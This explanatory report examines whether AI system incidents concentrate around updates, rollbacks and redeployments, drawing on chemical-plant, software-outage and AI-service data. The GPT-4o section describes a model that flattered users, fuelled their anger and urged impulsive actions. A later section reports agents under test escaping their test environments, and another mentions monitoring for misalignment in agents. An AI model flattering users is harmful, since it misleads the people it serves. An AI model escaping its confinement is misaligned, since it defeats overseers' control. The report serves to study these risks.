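# Incident risk during updates, rollbacks and redeployments of AI systems

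## What changes in a deployed AI system

A deployed AI system is one that people or other software already rely on, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or a model that sorts insurance claims. After deployment, developers train the model further, engineers move the work to different chips, and the operator (the organisation that runs the system for its users) edits the system's instructions, switches features on and off, and occasionally replaces a version with an older one. Here, a transition is any deliberate change in what the system runs or in whether it runs at all. An incident is an event in which the system harms people or property, or departs from its intended behaviour enough to need a response.

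Chemical plants treat modification as a hazard in itself, so they review, authorise and record changes before making them, under a formal procedure called management of change. Whether AI systems need a similar procedure depends partly on whether their incidents cluster around updates, rollbacks and redeployments, and answering that requires knowing what can change. Ordinary software changes only in its code. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022) lists three things that can change in a machine-learning system: the code, the model and the data. A present-day chatbot has more components that can change. The paper also warns that an update can hurt users solely by changing the model's behaviour, without any obvious software error.

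### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a subscriber asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets.

A user's message first reaches the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its context (the text it works from on a given turn) and runs it as a product. The harness determines which model will answer and how long that model reasons first. Two messages in one conversation may go to different models. By October 2025, for example, OpenAI was routing the parts of ChatGPT conversations that showed acute distress to particular models, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The operator's product teams change this layer all the time. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* have entries for 14 separate days of October 2026, though some concern payment methods and other matters that have little to do with the model. Users hear about new features,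 but a changed default is harder to notice. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the standard reasoning time of GPT-5.2 Thinking and unintentionally shortened the "Extended" setting as well. It corrected the error 25 days later.

The harness then places the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, before her question. The prompt is plain text, so an operator can change it quickly for all users at once. OpenAI changed its prompt on 22 January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Users can see some of these edits. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a prompt for its apps and updates it periodically. For current models, however, Anthropic's *System prompts* contains only one version, which applies to some chats with web search turned off. If the subscriber has web search on, the harness sends her question with a version that Anthropic does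 not publish.

Stored memory and web search results may be added to the prompt. Memory might include a remark the user made in the spring about kidney trouble, and a search might return pages on drug interactions. Memory changes as the user uses the product, without a release or review, although many products let users read and delete saved entries. Web pages change whenever their publishers edit them, and the user can check them only if the chatbot shows its sources. These changes are not transitions, because nobody at the operator decided on them, but a decision about where to search is a transition. For example, on 24 November 2026 OpenAI gave developers healthcare configurations whose web search uses a dedicated index of medical sources, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.

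Safety filters check incoming messages and outgoing answers. They are usually separate models or rules, set by the operator or its supplier. OpenAI added monitoring with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 that looks for misalignment (conduct at odds with what people intended) while the model works as an agent. This monitoring can stop a conversation for review. Users see a refusal or an interruption, but not the setting that caused it. It is hard to establish how often companies retune their filters. OpenAI's 2026 changelog entries on filters announce new tools, but none gives a date on which an existing filter became stricter or looser.

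The assembled text then goes to the serving stack, which is the hardware, compilers, routing, caches and sampling code that turn a request into an answer. At each step the model produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the sampling code picks one. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company runs Claude on three families of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, each with its own optimisations, and aims for equal quality on all of them. Infrastructure engineers own this layer and can change it several times in a week; the postmortem covers deployments on 25, 26 and 29 August 2025. If users notice a change, it is mostly in speed. On 3 February 2026 OpenAI told developers that GPT-5.2 now ran about 40% faster on an optimised stack, with the model's weights unchanged.

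The last layer of the system is the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that encode what the model has learned. Only the developer of a proprietary model can alter them directly. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the first year after its launch in May 2024, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The pace has since risen. OpenAI offers developers a pointer, which is a name that stands for whichever model ChatGPT currently uses. It issued or moved such a pointer nine times between 10 February and 24 November 2026, or about once every five weeks.

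A model's name does not reliably identify its version. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-5.6 Sol for ordinary chats but kept the name (*Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). The news site 9to5Mac reported that the version used in Work and Codex, OpenAI's products for office tasks and programming, did not change. For a while, two people using "GPT-5.6 Sol" could therefore have been using different models.

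### Kinds of transition

Developers first pre-train a language model on a very large body of text to produce a base model, then post-train that model into an assistant. Retraining repeats some or all of this work. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour. Both retraining and fine-tuning produce a new set of weights.

A configuration change alters a part of the system other than the model's weights, such as the system prompt, the default reasoning time, a filter's threshold or a routing rule. A replacement swaps the model for a different one. For example, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, conversations begun on it continued automatically on GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4 models.

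A rollback returns the system to an earlier version or configuration. In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. In a pause, the operator stops the system or one of its functions without replacing it. Redeployment returns the system to use after a pause or withdrawal. Even if the weights are identical, the system may have changed because the harness, the retrieved data or the users' habits changed in the meantime.

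Real releases tend to mix these kinds of change. Anthropic changed both the model and the configuration on 16 April 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.7 and added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, to cap the length of replies. The mixing can be easy to miss. GPT-5.1 had reasoning off by default, whereas GPT-5 had used a medium setting, so a developer who relied on the default and changed only the model's name in a request also changed the amount of reasoning.

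### Changes by the operator and changes by a supplier

OpenAI is both the operator of ChatGPT and the supplier of its model. A clinic whose booking assistant runs on a rented model is only an operator, and its supplier can change the model without any action by the clinic.

Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, offers customers with standard deployments three update policies. A deployment can move to each new default version as it appears, move only when its current version expires, or opt out of automatic upgrades. Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice before a new version becomes the default. Opting out only delays the change, because once Microsoft retires the old version, the deployment returns errors until the customer moves it to a supported one. A clinic that declines every update will therefore have an outage and then have to redeploy on a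 different model, perhaps in a hurry. Suppliers do warn customers of retirements. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI told users that it would remove its older image models on 1 December, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

Operators who want stability can request a snapshot, which is a dated version of a model, instead of an alias, which is a name the supplier may point to a different version. On 13 January 2026, OpenAI pointed several of its audio and video aliases to versions from December. Operators using those aliases got new models that day without changing their own code. The old versions remained available under their dated names.

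A snapshot keeps the weights fixed, but the supplier continues to change the system that runs them, as with the faster serving stack of February 2026. Advice to developers about such changes varies. When OpenAI fixed a bug in GPT-5.4's image encoder, which converts pictures into a form the model can process, it told developers they did not need to do anything. When it fixed an image-encoding bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna six months later, it advised developers who send images to rerun their evaluations. The later advice seems better, since an operator may have tuned its prompts and checks around the faulty behaviour.

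### The usual release path

OpenAI described its release process for ChatGPT models in May 2025, after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic (too eager to please). The process starts with post-training, in which developers first fine-tune a base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Teams test many small adjustments independently and then combine them into one candidate, so the evaluations that follow may be the first test of the combination.

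OpenAI next runs offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, with no live users involved. It treats the scores as a proxy for how useful people will find the model. Experienced staff also talk to the candidate, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations can block a launch. At the time, they mostly covered direct harms by a malicious user and answers on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also measured hallucination (confident falsehood) and deception, but more to follow progress than to stop a release. Models that might be at the frontier of capability also undergo checks for severe risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and red teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave.

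A candidate that passes goes into a small A/B test, in which a few users receive the new model and the company compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The company then releases the model to all users, which took two days for the GPT-4o update. OpenAI promised afterwards to let behavioural problems block a launch and to add an opt-in "alpha" test in some cases, so its current process probably differs in some details.

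OpenAI described its release process for new weights. The other layers have their own processes, which are often shorter. In 2025, Anthropic put infrastructure changes through benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, then released them first to a small "canary" group, a practice known as staged rollout. A system prompt can change much faster. OpenAI concluded that the GPT-4o update was misbehaving and edited ChatGPT's system prompt that night. Anthropic tested its cap on reply length internally for several weeks, but the cap still harmed coding quality, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The company has since committed to running a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

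### Three claims about change and failure

"Updates break AI systems" can mean that a change caused a particular failure, that a failure happened soon after a change, or that failures happen more often per hour while changes are under way. People easily confuse these claims, but each needs different evidence.

A change caused a failure if, without the change, the failure would not have occurred or would have been smaller. The direct test is to remove the change and see whether the failure stops or shrinks. In April 2026, Anthropic's engineers removed lines from Claude Code's system prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and they reverted the prompt. Failures often have more than one cause. From 5 August 2025, a routing error at Anthropic sent 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August then raised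 the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. If the share would otherwise have stayed at 0.8%, the load-balancing change accounts for 95% of the misrouted requests in that hour, but it had this effect only because the routing error already existed.

Timing is easier to establish, since it takes only two dates, but it is weaker evidence. Complaints about Claude spiked on that same 29 August, and Anthropic did not immediately connect them with a load-balancing change that looked standard. Between 4 March and 16 April 2026, Anthropic made three separate changes that worsened Claude Code. Each affected a different slice of traffic on its own schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline that no single date explained. Frequent changes also make coincidences almost certain. Every day of October 2026 fell within a week of an entry in ChatGPT's release notes, so any failure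 that month came soon after a change.

Failures concentrate in transitions if incidents occur at a higher rate soon after a transition than at other times, or $N_T/H_T > N_S/H_S$. Here $N_T$ is the number of incidents within a fixed window after each transition, $H_T$ is the total hours in those windows, and $N_S$ and $H_S$ are the same quantities for the rest of the period. For example, 287 days passed between the first and last of OpenAI's nine pointer changes in 2026. Seven-day windows after each change cover 56 of those days, or about 20% of the time, so about 20% of incidents would fall inside them by chance. If 40% did, the rate inside would be 2.75 times the rate outside.

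Even a ratio like that would not show what caused the incidents. Users and staff watch a system more closely just after a release, so the same number of faults produces more reports. The ratio could also be near one even if changes caused every incident, because a fault introduced by an update may go unnoticed for weeks, or because the operator changes so many layers so often that hardly any quiet hours remain for comparison.

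## Whether failures concentrate in periods of change

### Startups at chemical plants

Process-safety engineers have long held that accidents cluster around startups and shutdowns. They usually support this with two numbers, the share of incidents in such periods and the share of time that the periods take up. Together the two numbers give a ratio of incident rates. If a share $s$ of incidents happens in transitions, and transitions fill a share $f$ of the time, the rate ratio is

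$$R = \frac{s/f}{(1-s)/(1-f)}$$

If half of all incidents happen in a tenth of the time, $R$ is 9.

*CSB Investigations of Incidents during Startups and Shutdowns*, a digest from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, gives the well-known figure that incidents occur "five times more often during startup than during normal operations". The Board credits the figure to the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry-sponsored membership organisation, which published it in a 1995 guideline and cited the insurance broker Marsh McLennan's 1992 list of large property losses. The sample therefore seems to consist of costly accidents from 1992 or earlier. EPA's *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup* (2021) still relies on the digest for the claim that startups and other non-routine operations have a disproportionate number of accidents,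 and adds no new count.

The Board also credits CCPS with finding that most incidents happen during startup, although startup is only a small part of a plant's operating life. The two claims are hard to reconcile. If $R$ is 5, startup accounts for more than half of incidents only if it takes up more than a sixth of the time, or about two months a year. "Five times more often" might instead mean that five incidents happen during startup for every one in normal operation. Startup would then account for 83% of incidents, and if it took up 5% of the time, $R$ would be 95.

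The digest also cites a 2010 study for the claim that 50% of incidents in refining happen during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. The study is an article in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, *Tame Your Transient Operations*, in which two ExxonMobil engineers recommend a hazard review method their company uses. They write that a typical refinery or petrochemical plant spends less than 10% of its time in transient operations but has more than 50% of its incidents during them, which makes $R$ at least 9. Their data come from a 1998 analysis by I. M. Duguid. LNS Research, an industry analyst firm, says in its blog post *Why 10% of Your Operations Cause 50% of Your Safety Incidents* that the analysis covered 500 incidents from a 1996 collection and that newer data are not readily available.

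The two engineers define transient operations broadly, to include runaway reactions, emergency responses and any loss of containment as well as planned startups. Under this definition, a leak that begins during steady running would itself put the plant into transient operation. If Duguid used a similar definition, part of the 50% follows from the definition alone.

The largest ratios come from Bridges and Clark (2011), in *How to Efficiently Perform the Hazard Evaluation (PHA)*. They work for a consultancy that sells hazard reviews and training, so they have a commercial interest in the problem they describe. They estimate that about 70% of major accidents happen during non-routine operation, and that such operation takes up 5% of the year or less. They cite earlier research for a range of 60% to 75% between 1970 and 1989. A poll of more than 50 of their clients also produced 70%, and 31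 of the 47 major accidents (66%) in their own list from 1987 to 2010 happened during non-routine operation. With $f$ at 5%, a share of 66% gives an $R$ of 37, and 75% gives 57.

However, their 5% time share covers only time when a plant is shut down, while eight of the 31 accidents happened during online maintenance, in which workers repair one section while the plant runs. Counting those eight as normal operation lowers $R$ from 37 to 18. Their list also contradicts the claim that most accidents happen during startup, since only 13 of the 47 happened then.

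Analysts can also classify the same accident differently. At First Chemical in Mississippi in 2002, steam leaked through valves and heated the raw material in a distillation column until it exploded. Operators had shut the column down five weeks earlier and thought it was isolated. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board uses the explosion as an example of the danger of startups and shutdowns, while Bridges and Clark list it under normal operation.

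The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *After Katrina* (2005), a bulletin for Gulf Coast plants about to restart after the hurricane, gives a much lower share. Of 38 significant incidents the Board had investigated since 1998, three happened during the startup of continuous processes, which run without interruption rather than in batches. Those three killed 22 people. The Board mentions other accidents during batch startups and during maintenance after a power outage but does not count them, so 3 in 38 (8%) is a minimum for startups in general. If startups of continuous processes take 5% of the time, $R$ is 1.6. If they take 1.7%, or about six days a year, $R$ is 5.

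| Source | Incidents counted | Share in transitions | Share of time | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Chemical Safety Board, citing CCPS | Large property losses to 1992 | "Majority" (startup) | "Small portion" | 5 (as stated) |
| Chemical Processing | 500 incidents, collected in 1996 | Over 50% | Under 10% | Over 9 |
| Bridges and Clark, own list | 47 major accidents, 1987–2010 | 66% | 5% | 37 |
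| Bridges and Clark, top of range | Major accidents, 1970–1989 | 75% | 5% | 57 |
| U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2005 | 38 investigated incidents | 8% (continuous startups) | 5% (assumed) | 1.6 |

The result depends heavily on the share of time spent in startup or shutdown, and it is unclear whether anyone records it. A speaker answering questions in Chemical Processing's *What Is the Best Way to Manage Transient Operations* knew of nobody who logs general statistics on startups or shutdowns. AIChE's newer *Understanding and Managing Risk During Transient Operations* describes a guideline that draws on more than fifty incidents, but all of them happened during a startup or shutdown, so they cannot show how much more dangerous those periods are than normal operation.

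Startups are still plausibly riskier per hour. Operators run many automatic systems by hand during startup and bypass some safeguards, and they are out of practice because startups are rare. Bridges and Clark estimate that a worker's chance of making a mistake when following a procedure is above 1%, and that it can reach 10% per task in non-routine operation. Over ten tasks, going from 1% to 10% raises the chance of at least one mistake from about 10% to 65%. But estimates of $R$ range from under 2 to over 50, so none of them is fit to use as a multiplier.

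They also apply only partly to AI systems. A plant startup often puts the same equipment back into use, so it resembles a redeployment after a pause more than an update. Engineers at AI companies also release changes often, so lack of practice is a weaker explanation for their mistakes.

### Software outages

The usual figure for software comes from Google's *Introduction* to site reliability engineering, its discipline for running large services, which attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. The chapter gives no sample or method for this figure. It also describes "a new type of user traffic" as a kind of change. This meaning of change is broader than a transition, because the operator does not decide how people use its service.

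*Results of Postmortem Analysis*, an appendix to Google's *Site Reliability Workbook*, has better data. Google's engineers write a review, called a postmortem, after a significant incident, and use a standard template to record the trigger and the root cause separately. In a sample of thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017, binary pushes (releases of a new version of a program) triggered 37% of outages and configuration pushes triggered 31%, for a total of 68%. Changes in user behaviour triggered 9%, and hardware triggered 2%.

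The fault behind an outage may be older than the event that triggered it. In its breakdown by root cause, Google attributes 41% of outages to software and only 7% to deployment planning.

The 68% is a share of causes, and turning it into a rate takes some assumptions. Suppose that every push opens a window of fixed length, that all push-triggered outages happen inside these windows, and that other outages fall evenly over time. If pushes trigger a share $c$ of outages, and the windows cover a share $f$ of the time, the share of outages inside the windows is $s = c + (1-c)f$. Substituting this into the formula for $R$ gives

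$$R = 1 + \frac{c}{(1-c)f}$$

When $c$ is 0.68, $R$ is about 44 if the windows cover 5% of the time, 5 if they cover 50% and 3.4 if they cover 90%. If they cover all of it, $R$ is undefined because no quiet hours remain.

An operator deciding whether to make a change needs to know the chance that it will cause an incident. That chance can't be calculated from Google's table, which does not include the number of pushes. If 680 outages came from 68,000 pushes, the chance is 1%, but if they came from 6.8 million pushes, it is 0.01%.

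The chance that a change causes an incident can also depend on how often changes happen. In *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, Walcer, Guliani and colleagues describe an outage of Google's payments system in March 2022. Engineers had removed every use of a database field from the code and then deleted the field, but one part of the system had a slow release schedule and was still running an older version that needed it. They conclude that shorter gaps between releases make each release less likely to go wrong. If so, an operator that halves its number of updates may cut its incidents by less than half. This is one case from one company, but the mechanism seems general, because a longer gap leaves more differences between the running system and the code engineers are looking at.

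Changes appear to play a smaller role in Google's public incident reports. *Linking Software Changes to Incident Reports* (Bunschoten, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, classified 258 reports that mentioned a root cause. Code defects, configuration errors and version incompatibilities, the categories closest to changes, made up 107 of them (41%). The largest category was overload, with 57 reports (22%), and 56 reports were too unclear to classify. Bunschoten labelled 50 reports by hand and used a machine classifier with a measured accuracy of 88% for the rest. Classification errors could explain a difference of a few points, but not the gap between 41% and 70%. That gap probably comes partly from the unclear reports and partly from the sample, because Google chooses which incidents to describe in public.

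### Outages at AI services

Microsoft staff have contributed to two studies of failures in the company's AI services. Neither was designed to measure the effect of changes, but both give enough detail to estimate it roughly.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines incidents at services such as Azure OpenAI between June 2020 and February 2024. Its detailed section covers only high-severity incidents with a full root-cause analysis. It gives only percentages because company policy kept the number of incidents secret.

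Configuration updates caused 6.4% of these incidents. That figure understates the role of changes, because the study counts code bugs (21.5%), other misconfiguration (13.1%) and operation errors (12.7%) separately, and any of these could have arrived with an update. Engineers ended 15.2% of incidents with a rollback, which suggests that at least roughly that share followed a change. Infrastructure problems and customers' usage accounted for 41.3%, and changes by the operator probably seldom cause these. The share of incidents that involved a change is therefore likely between 15% and 59%.

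When incidents are classified by symptom, deployment failures made up 35.7% of them. For example, customers' fine-tuned models did not go live on time in one region. In such cases the deployment itself failed, rather than breaking a system that was already running. A breakdown by root cause does not separate these two kinds of failure.

Microsoft's incident numbers also jumped after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, to nearly ten times their level in the GPT-3.5 period. Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to the millions of people who started using the technology, rather than to the new model. Incident counts from before and after a release are therefore comparable only when divided by use as well as by time.

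*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examines 156 incidents from April to June 2025 at a Microsoft platform that runs language, vision and speech models. It counts incidents of severity 2 or 2.5, on a scale from 0 (most critical) to 4, because these affect customers. Its breakdown lists only two of the 156 as happening during a rollout.

However, they sorted incidents by what failed, not by what triggered the failure. About 20 incidents came from wrong or missing headers, the metadata sent with a request, and the team responded by adding header checks to its rollouts. About eight more came from misconfigured deployment templates. If all of these involved a change, the total is about 30 incidents, or 19%. Timeouts and exhausted resources in the software that runs the models accounted for about 65 incidents (42%), and most of those seem to have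 come from long requests and heavy load.

Neither study gives a rate of incidents per change. Ranganathan and colleagues may have had the data to calculate one, since they used operational logs and the deployment schedule for each day. They also mention major deployment freezes, when engineers hold back releases. Comparing incidents per request inside and outside these freezes would directly test whether failures concentrate in periods of change, provided the freezes did not coincide with unusual traffic.

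The closest thing to a record over time is *RTP-LLM* (2026), a paper on Alibaba's software for running language models. It tracks one production cluster for about 80 days and marks each version update. The share of failed requests declined across successive updates even though daily volume grew, and later in the period it stayed below 0.01% on nearly all days. Some updates sharply reduced errors from known bugs on the day of release. This is the developer's own account of a single cluster, but it suggests that updates can reduce risk as well as add it, and that an operator that stops updating keeps its existing bugs.

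This evidence is mostly about whether a service responds, and much less about whether it behaves well. In Chen and colleagues' sample, 14.5% of incidents involved invalid output, which includes poor answers (10.7%) and malfunctioning content filters (3.8%). A count of failed requests would miss a problem like the 2025 GPT-4o update, because the model still responded promptly even though its answers were sycophantic.

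### Attribution, dormant faults and overload

Investigators have good reason to look at recent changes first, since a change has a date and often an easy remedy. But this habit can inflate the share of incidents they attribute to changes. If changes arrive at random at an average of one a day, the chance that at least one fell in the 24 hours before any given moment is $1 - e^{-1}$, or 63%. At three a day it is 95%. At one change a day, an investigator who always blamed a change made in the 24 hours before an incident would therefore get a figure close to Google's, even if every change were harmless. Google's engineers presumably do better, because under the company's guidance they should find all root causes of an incident.

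Reversing the change is a stronger test of whether it caused the incident, but some of the 15.2% of incidents that Microsoft's engineers ended with a rollback may still have had other causes. A rollback often restarts the affected servers, which can clear a fault by itself, and 19.7% of incidents in the same study went away without any repair.

People watch systems more closely after a release, which distorts the figures most when people rather than automatic monitors find the faults. At Microsoft, people reported 38.3% of generative-AI incidents, compared with 13.7% at other cloud services, so the distortion is probably larger for AI.

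Both Microsoft studies also assigned each incident a single cause. Ranganathan and colleagues chose the cause that came earliest in the incident summary, and Chen and colleagues chose the most prominent one. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, engineers doing maintenance configured far fewer copies of a model than the service needed, and performance suffered. Someone classifying this incident could record it as overload or as misconfiguration, and only misconfiguration would point to a change.

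Dormant faults bias the timing in the opposite direction. In 2013 a heat exchanger at the Williams olefins plant in Geismar ruptured as operators were putting it into service, killing two people. Years earlier the company had installed valves that could trap liquid in the exchanger, and its management-of-change procedures had failed to identify the danger. The EPA treats this as a startup accident. Someone counting by cause could assign it to the valve installation, but it happened long after any reasonable window following that change had closed.

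Software faults can also take time to cause failures. Walcer and colleagues report that in March 2020, a change in traffic patterns triggered an unknown bug in a model of networking device used throughout Google's network, causing a regional outage. At Microsoft, defective error handling could leave an invalid model serving requests after a failed deployment. Anthropic's routing error of August 2025 did most of its damage weeks after it appeared.

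Of the 107 incidents in Bunschoten's categories closest to changes, 83 followed a recent change or event, and the other 24 (22%) came from an older fault or had unclear timing. If the same share of push-triggered outages at Google surfaced at random times, the rate ratio for windows covering 5% of the time would fall from 44 to 24. Windows that are too short would lower it further. Bunschoten also cites a 2023 study of online services by Wu and colleagues, in which the 75th-percentile detection time was 26.8 times as long for change-induced incidents as for others.

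Many incidents follow no change by the operator. Besides the overloads at Google and Microsoft, 14.1% of incidents in the study by Chen and colleagues came from customers using a service incorrectly. In another incident, a malicious user bypassed a limit on batch size, and engineers had to block the account and start enforcing the limit. Data drift, in which inputs gradually stop resembling the data a model learned from, would seldom appear in outage statistics, because the service keeps running while its answers get worse.

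These incidents limit what any review of changes can achieve. If changes cause 15% to 59% of serious incidents in Microsoft's services, as estimated, a review that caught every bad change would still leave at least 41%. It might help a little with the rest, because responding to an incident often involves a transition. According to Walcer and colleagues, Google's engineers tried a risky procedure to shed load during a 15-minute YouTube outage in 2016, and it set off a cascading failure. A bug had caused the original outage, but an investigator could reasonably attribute the later damage to a change.

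### Agents under test in 2026

In 2026, AI agents under test reached systems outside the test environment. Whether such incidents happened in a transition depends almost entirely on how "transition" is defined. Under a strict definition that counts only changes to a deployed system, none of them did, because a model in a pre-release test is not yet deployed, and testing a model already in use elsewhere does not change the version that customers have.

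On a looser reading, a new test setup is a transition. Engineers choose a harness, connect tools, set limits on network access and switch the system on, and a mistake in any of these steps can let an agent escape. This reading fits the mechanism better, since the faults resemble those of a bad configuration change. But if every new setup counts and each test has a new setup, then all of the incidents and all of the testing happened in transitions, so $s$ and $f$ are both 1 and there is no stable period for comparison.

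The same incidents can therefore support a figure of 0% or 100%, and neither measures risk well. For tests, the number of escapes per run would be more informative. It can be calculated without data from quiet hours, and developers could use it to compare a new setup with one they have used many times.

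## How retraining and fine-tuning cause unintended changes

A regression is something a system did acceptably before a change and does worse after it. An engineer who edits one function in an ordinary program can usually check for regressions by listing the other parts that depend on it and testing those. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021), an early study of regressions in language models, explains that the usual software tests do not carry over because a neural network does not divide into separate functional parts, so developers cannot test only the part that changed. The study found regressions even after very slight changes to the training process.

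### Why training for one behaviour moves others

Training adjusts a model's weights to make the desired outputs more likely on the training examples, but the same weights also produce the model's answers to everything else. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to be warmer in casual conversation. This may also make it warmer about a bad business plan, and nothing in training corrects that unless the training data includes bad business plans.

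Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for this kind of spillover inside models. They recorded models' activations (the internal numbers a model computes as it reads a prompt) before and after fine-tuning on narrow data. The activations for unrelated test prompts shifted in directions that overlapped moderately to strongly with the shifts for training prompts. This is a correlation, but one would expect it if shared weights spread the change. They also tried different learning schedules on one narrow task, but found no strong example of a schedule that taught the task equally well with less damage elsewhere.

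Retraining from scratch also introduces randomness. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two copies of an image classifier in *Positive-Congruent Training* that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test images. Training reduces the average error, and many sets of weights reach the same average while making mistakes on different inputs. Retraining will therefore change which cases fail, even when it is meant to change nothing.

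In reinforcement learning, the goals themselves can conflict, because training follows a weighted total of the reward signals. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer about the business plan 0.2 points above a flattering one, while a signal based on user ratings scores the flattering answer 0.3 points above the frank one. If the user signal has weight $w$ and the primary signal has weight $1-w$, the frank answer leads by

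$$0.2(1-w) - 0.3w = 0.2 - 0.5w$$

When $w$ is 0.3, the frank answer scores 0.05 higher and training favours it, but above 0.4 training favours the flattering one, even though nobody changed the primary signal.

Two changes that pass their tests separately can also fail together. Suppose another team halves the frank answer's lead on the primary signal, from 0.2 to 0.1. Without the user signal, the frank answer still leads by 0.1. With both changes, and $w$ at 0.3, the lead is $0.1 \times 0.7 - 0.3 \times 0.3 = -0.02$, so the model learns to flatter. Testing every combination is rarely practical, since ten candidate changes form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more.

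### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 seems to have failed in roughly this way. By OpenAI's account, the update combined candidate improvements, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In some cases, the chatbot's stored memory of a user made the sycophancy worse.

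Before the launch, the offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its release evaluations measured sycophancy. The only warning came from some expert testers, who thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

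OpenAI had to choose between its measurements and its testers' impressions, and it launched the update because the users who had tried it responded well. It later described this as the wrong call. The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it appeared, because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to earn good ones. Flattery would therefore improve the model's test results.

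The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI then monitored early use for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was misbehaving. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Late that night OpenAI patched the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. The rollback ended about five days after the first release, and it could not retract the advice users had already received. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

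The update almost certainly caused the sycophancy, but it is less certain which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second account, on 2 May, it blamed the combination of changes and called this an early assessment. In neither account did OpenAI report how sycophantic the model was before and after the update, or whether it had trained the same model without the thumbs signal, which would directly test that signal's effect.

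OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions or indirect measurements and the A/B results look good. This was the situation it faced in April. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. The commitment to act on impressions is probably the hardest to keep, since experienced testers may feel uneasy about many good updates too, and each delay has drawbacks.

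### New errors behind a better average

The sycophancy was broad enough for OpenAI to recognise it within days. Other regressions are scattered over individual cases, where a rise in average accuracy can hide them. A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Yan and colleagues define the negative flip rate (NFR) as the share of all test cases that change in this way:

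$$\text{NFR} = \frac{\text{cases the old version got right and the new version gets wrong}}{\text{all cases}}$$

Suppose a company tests two versions of a model on 1,000 tasks. The old version gets 800 right and the new one gets 840, but the new one fails 60 tasks that the old one got right.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
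| Old version wrong | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

The negative flip rate is 6%. The net gain of 40 tasks combines 100 repairs and 60 new errors. The company could not have calculated the number of new errors from the two accuracy figures, which are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 160 negative flips. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, about 128 tasks would be negative flips ($0.8 \times 0.16 \times 1{,}000$), and the actual 60 is 47% of that. Yan and colleagues call this percentage the relative negative flip rate and use it to compare tests on which models have different accuracy.

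New errors do extra harm when people have learned where a system usually fails. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, hired online workers to judge whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned a worker 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and working out the answer without the AI earned nothing. A worker who always accepted the advice would break even, so workers could make money only by learning which objects the AI got wrong, such as blue squares.

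After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. One group received an update that only removed errors, so the AI might now fail only on small blue squares. Another group received an equally accurate update that also introduced new errors. The first group's performance improved, but the second group did worse than workers whose AI stayed at 80%.

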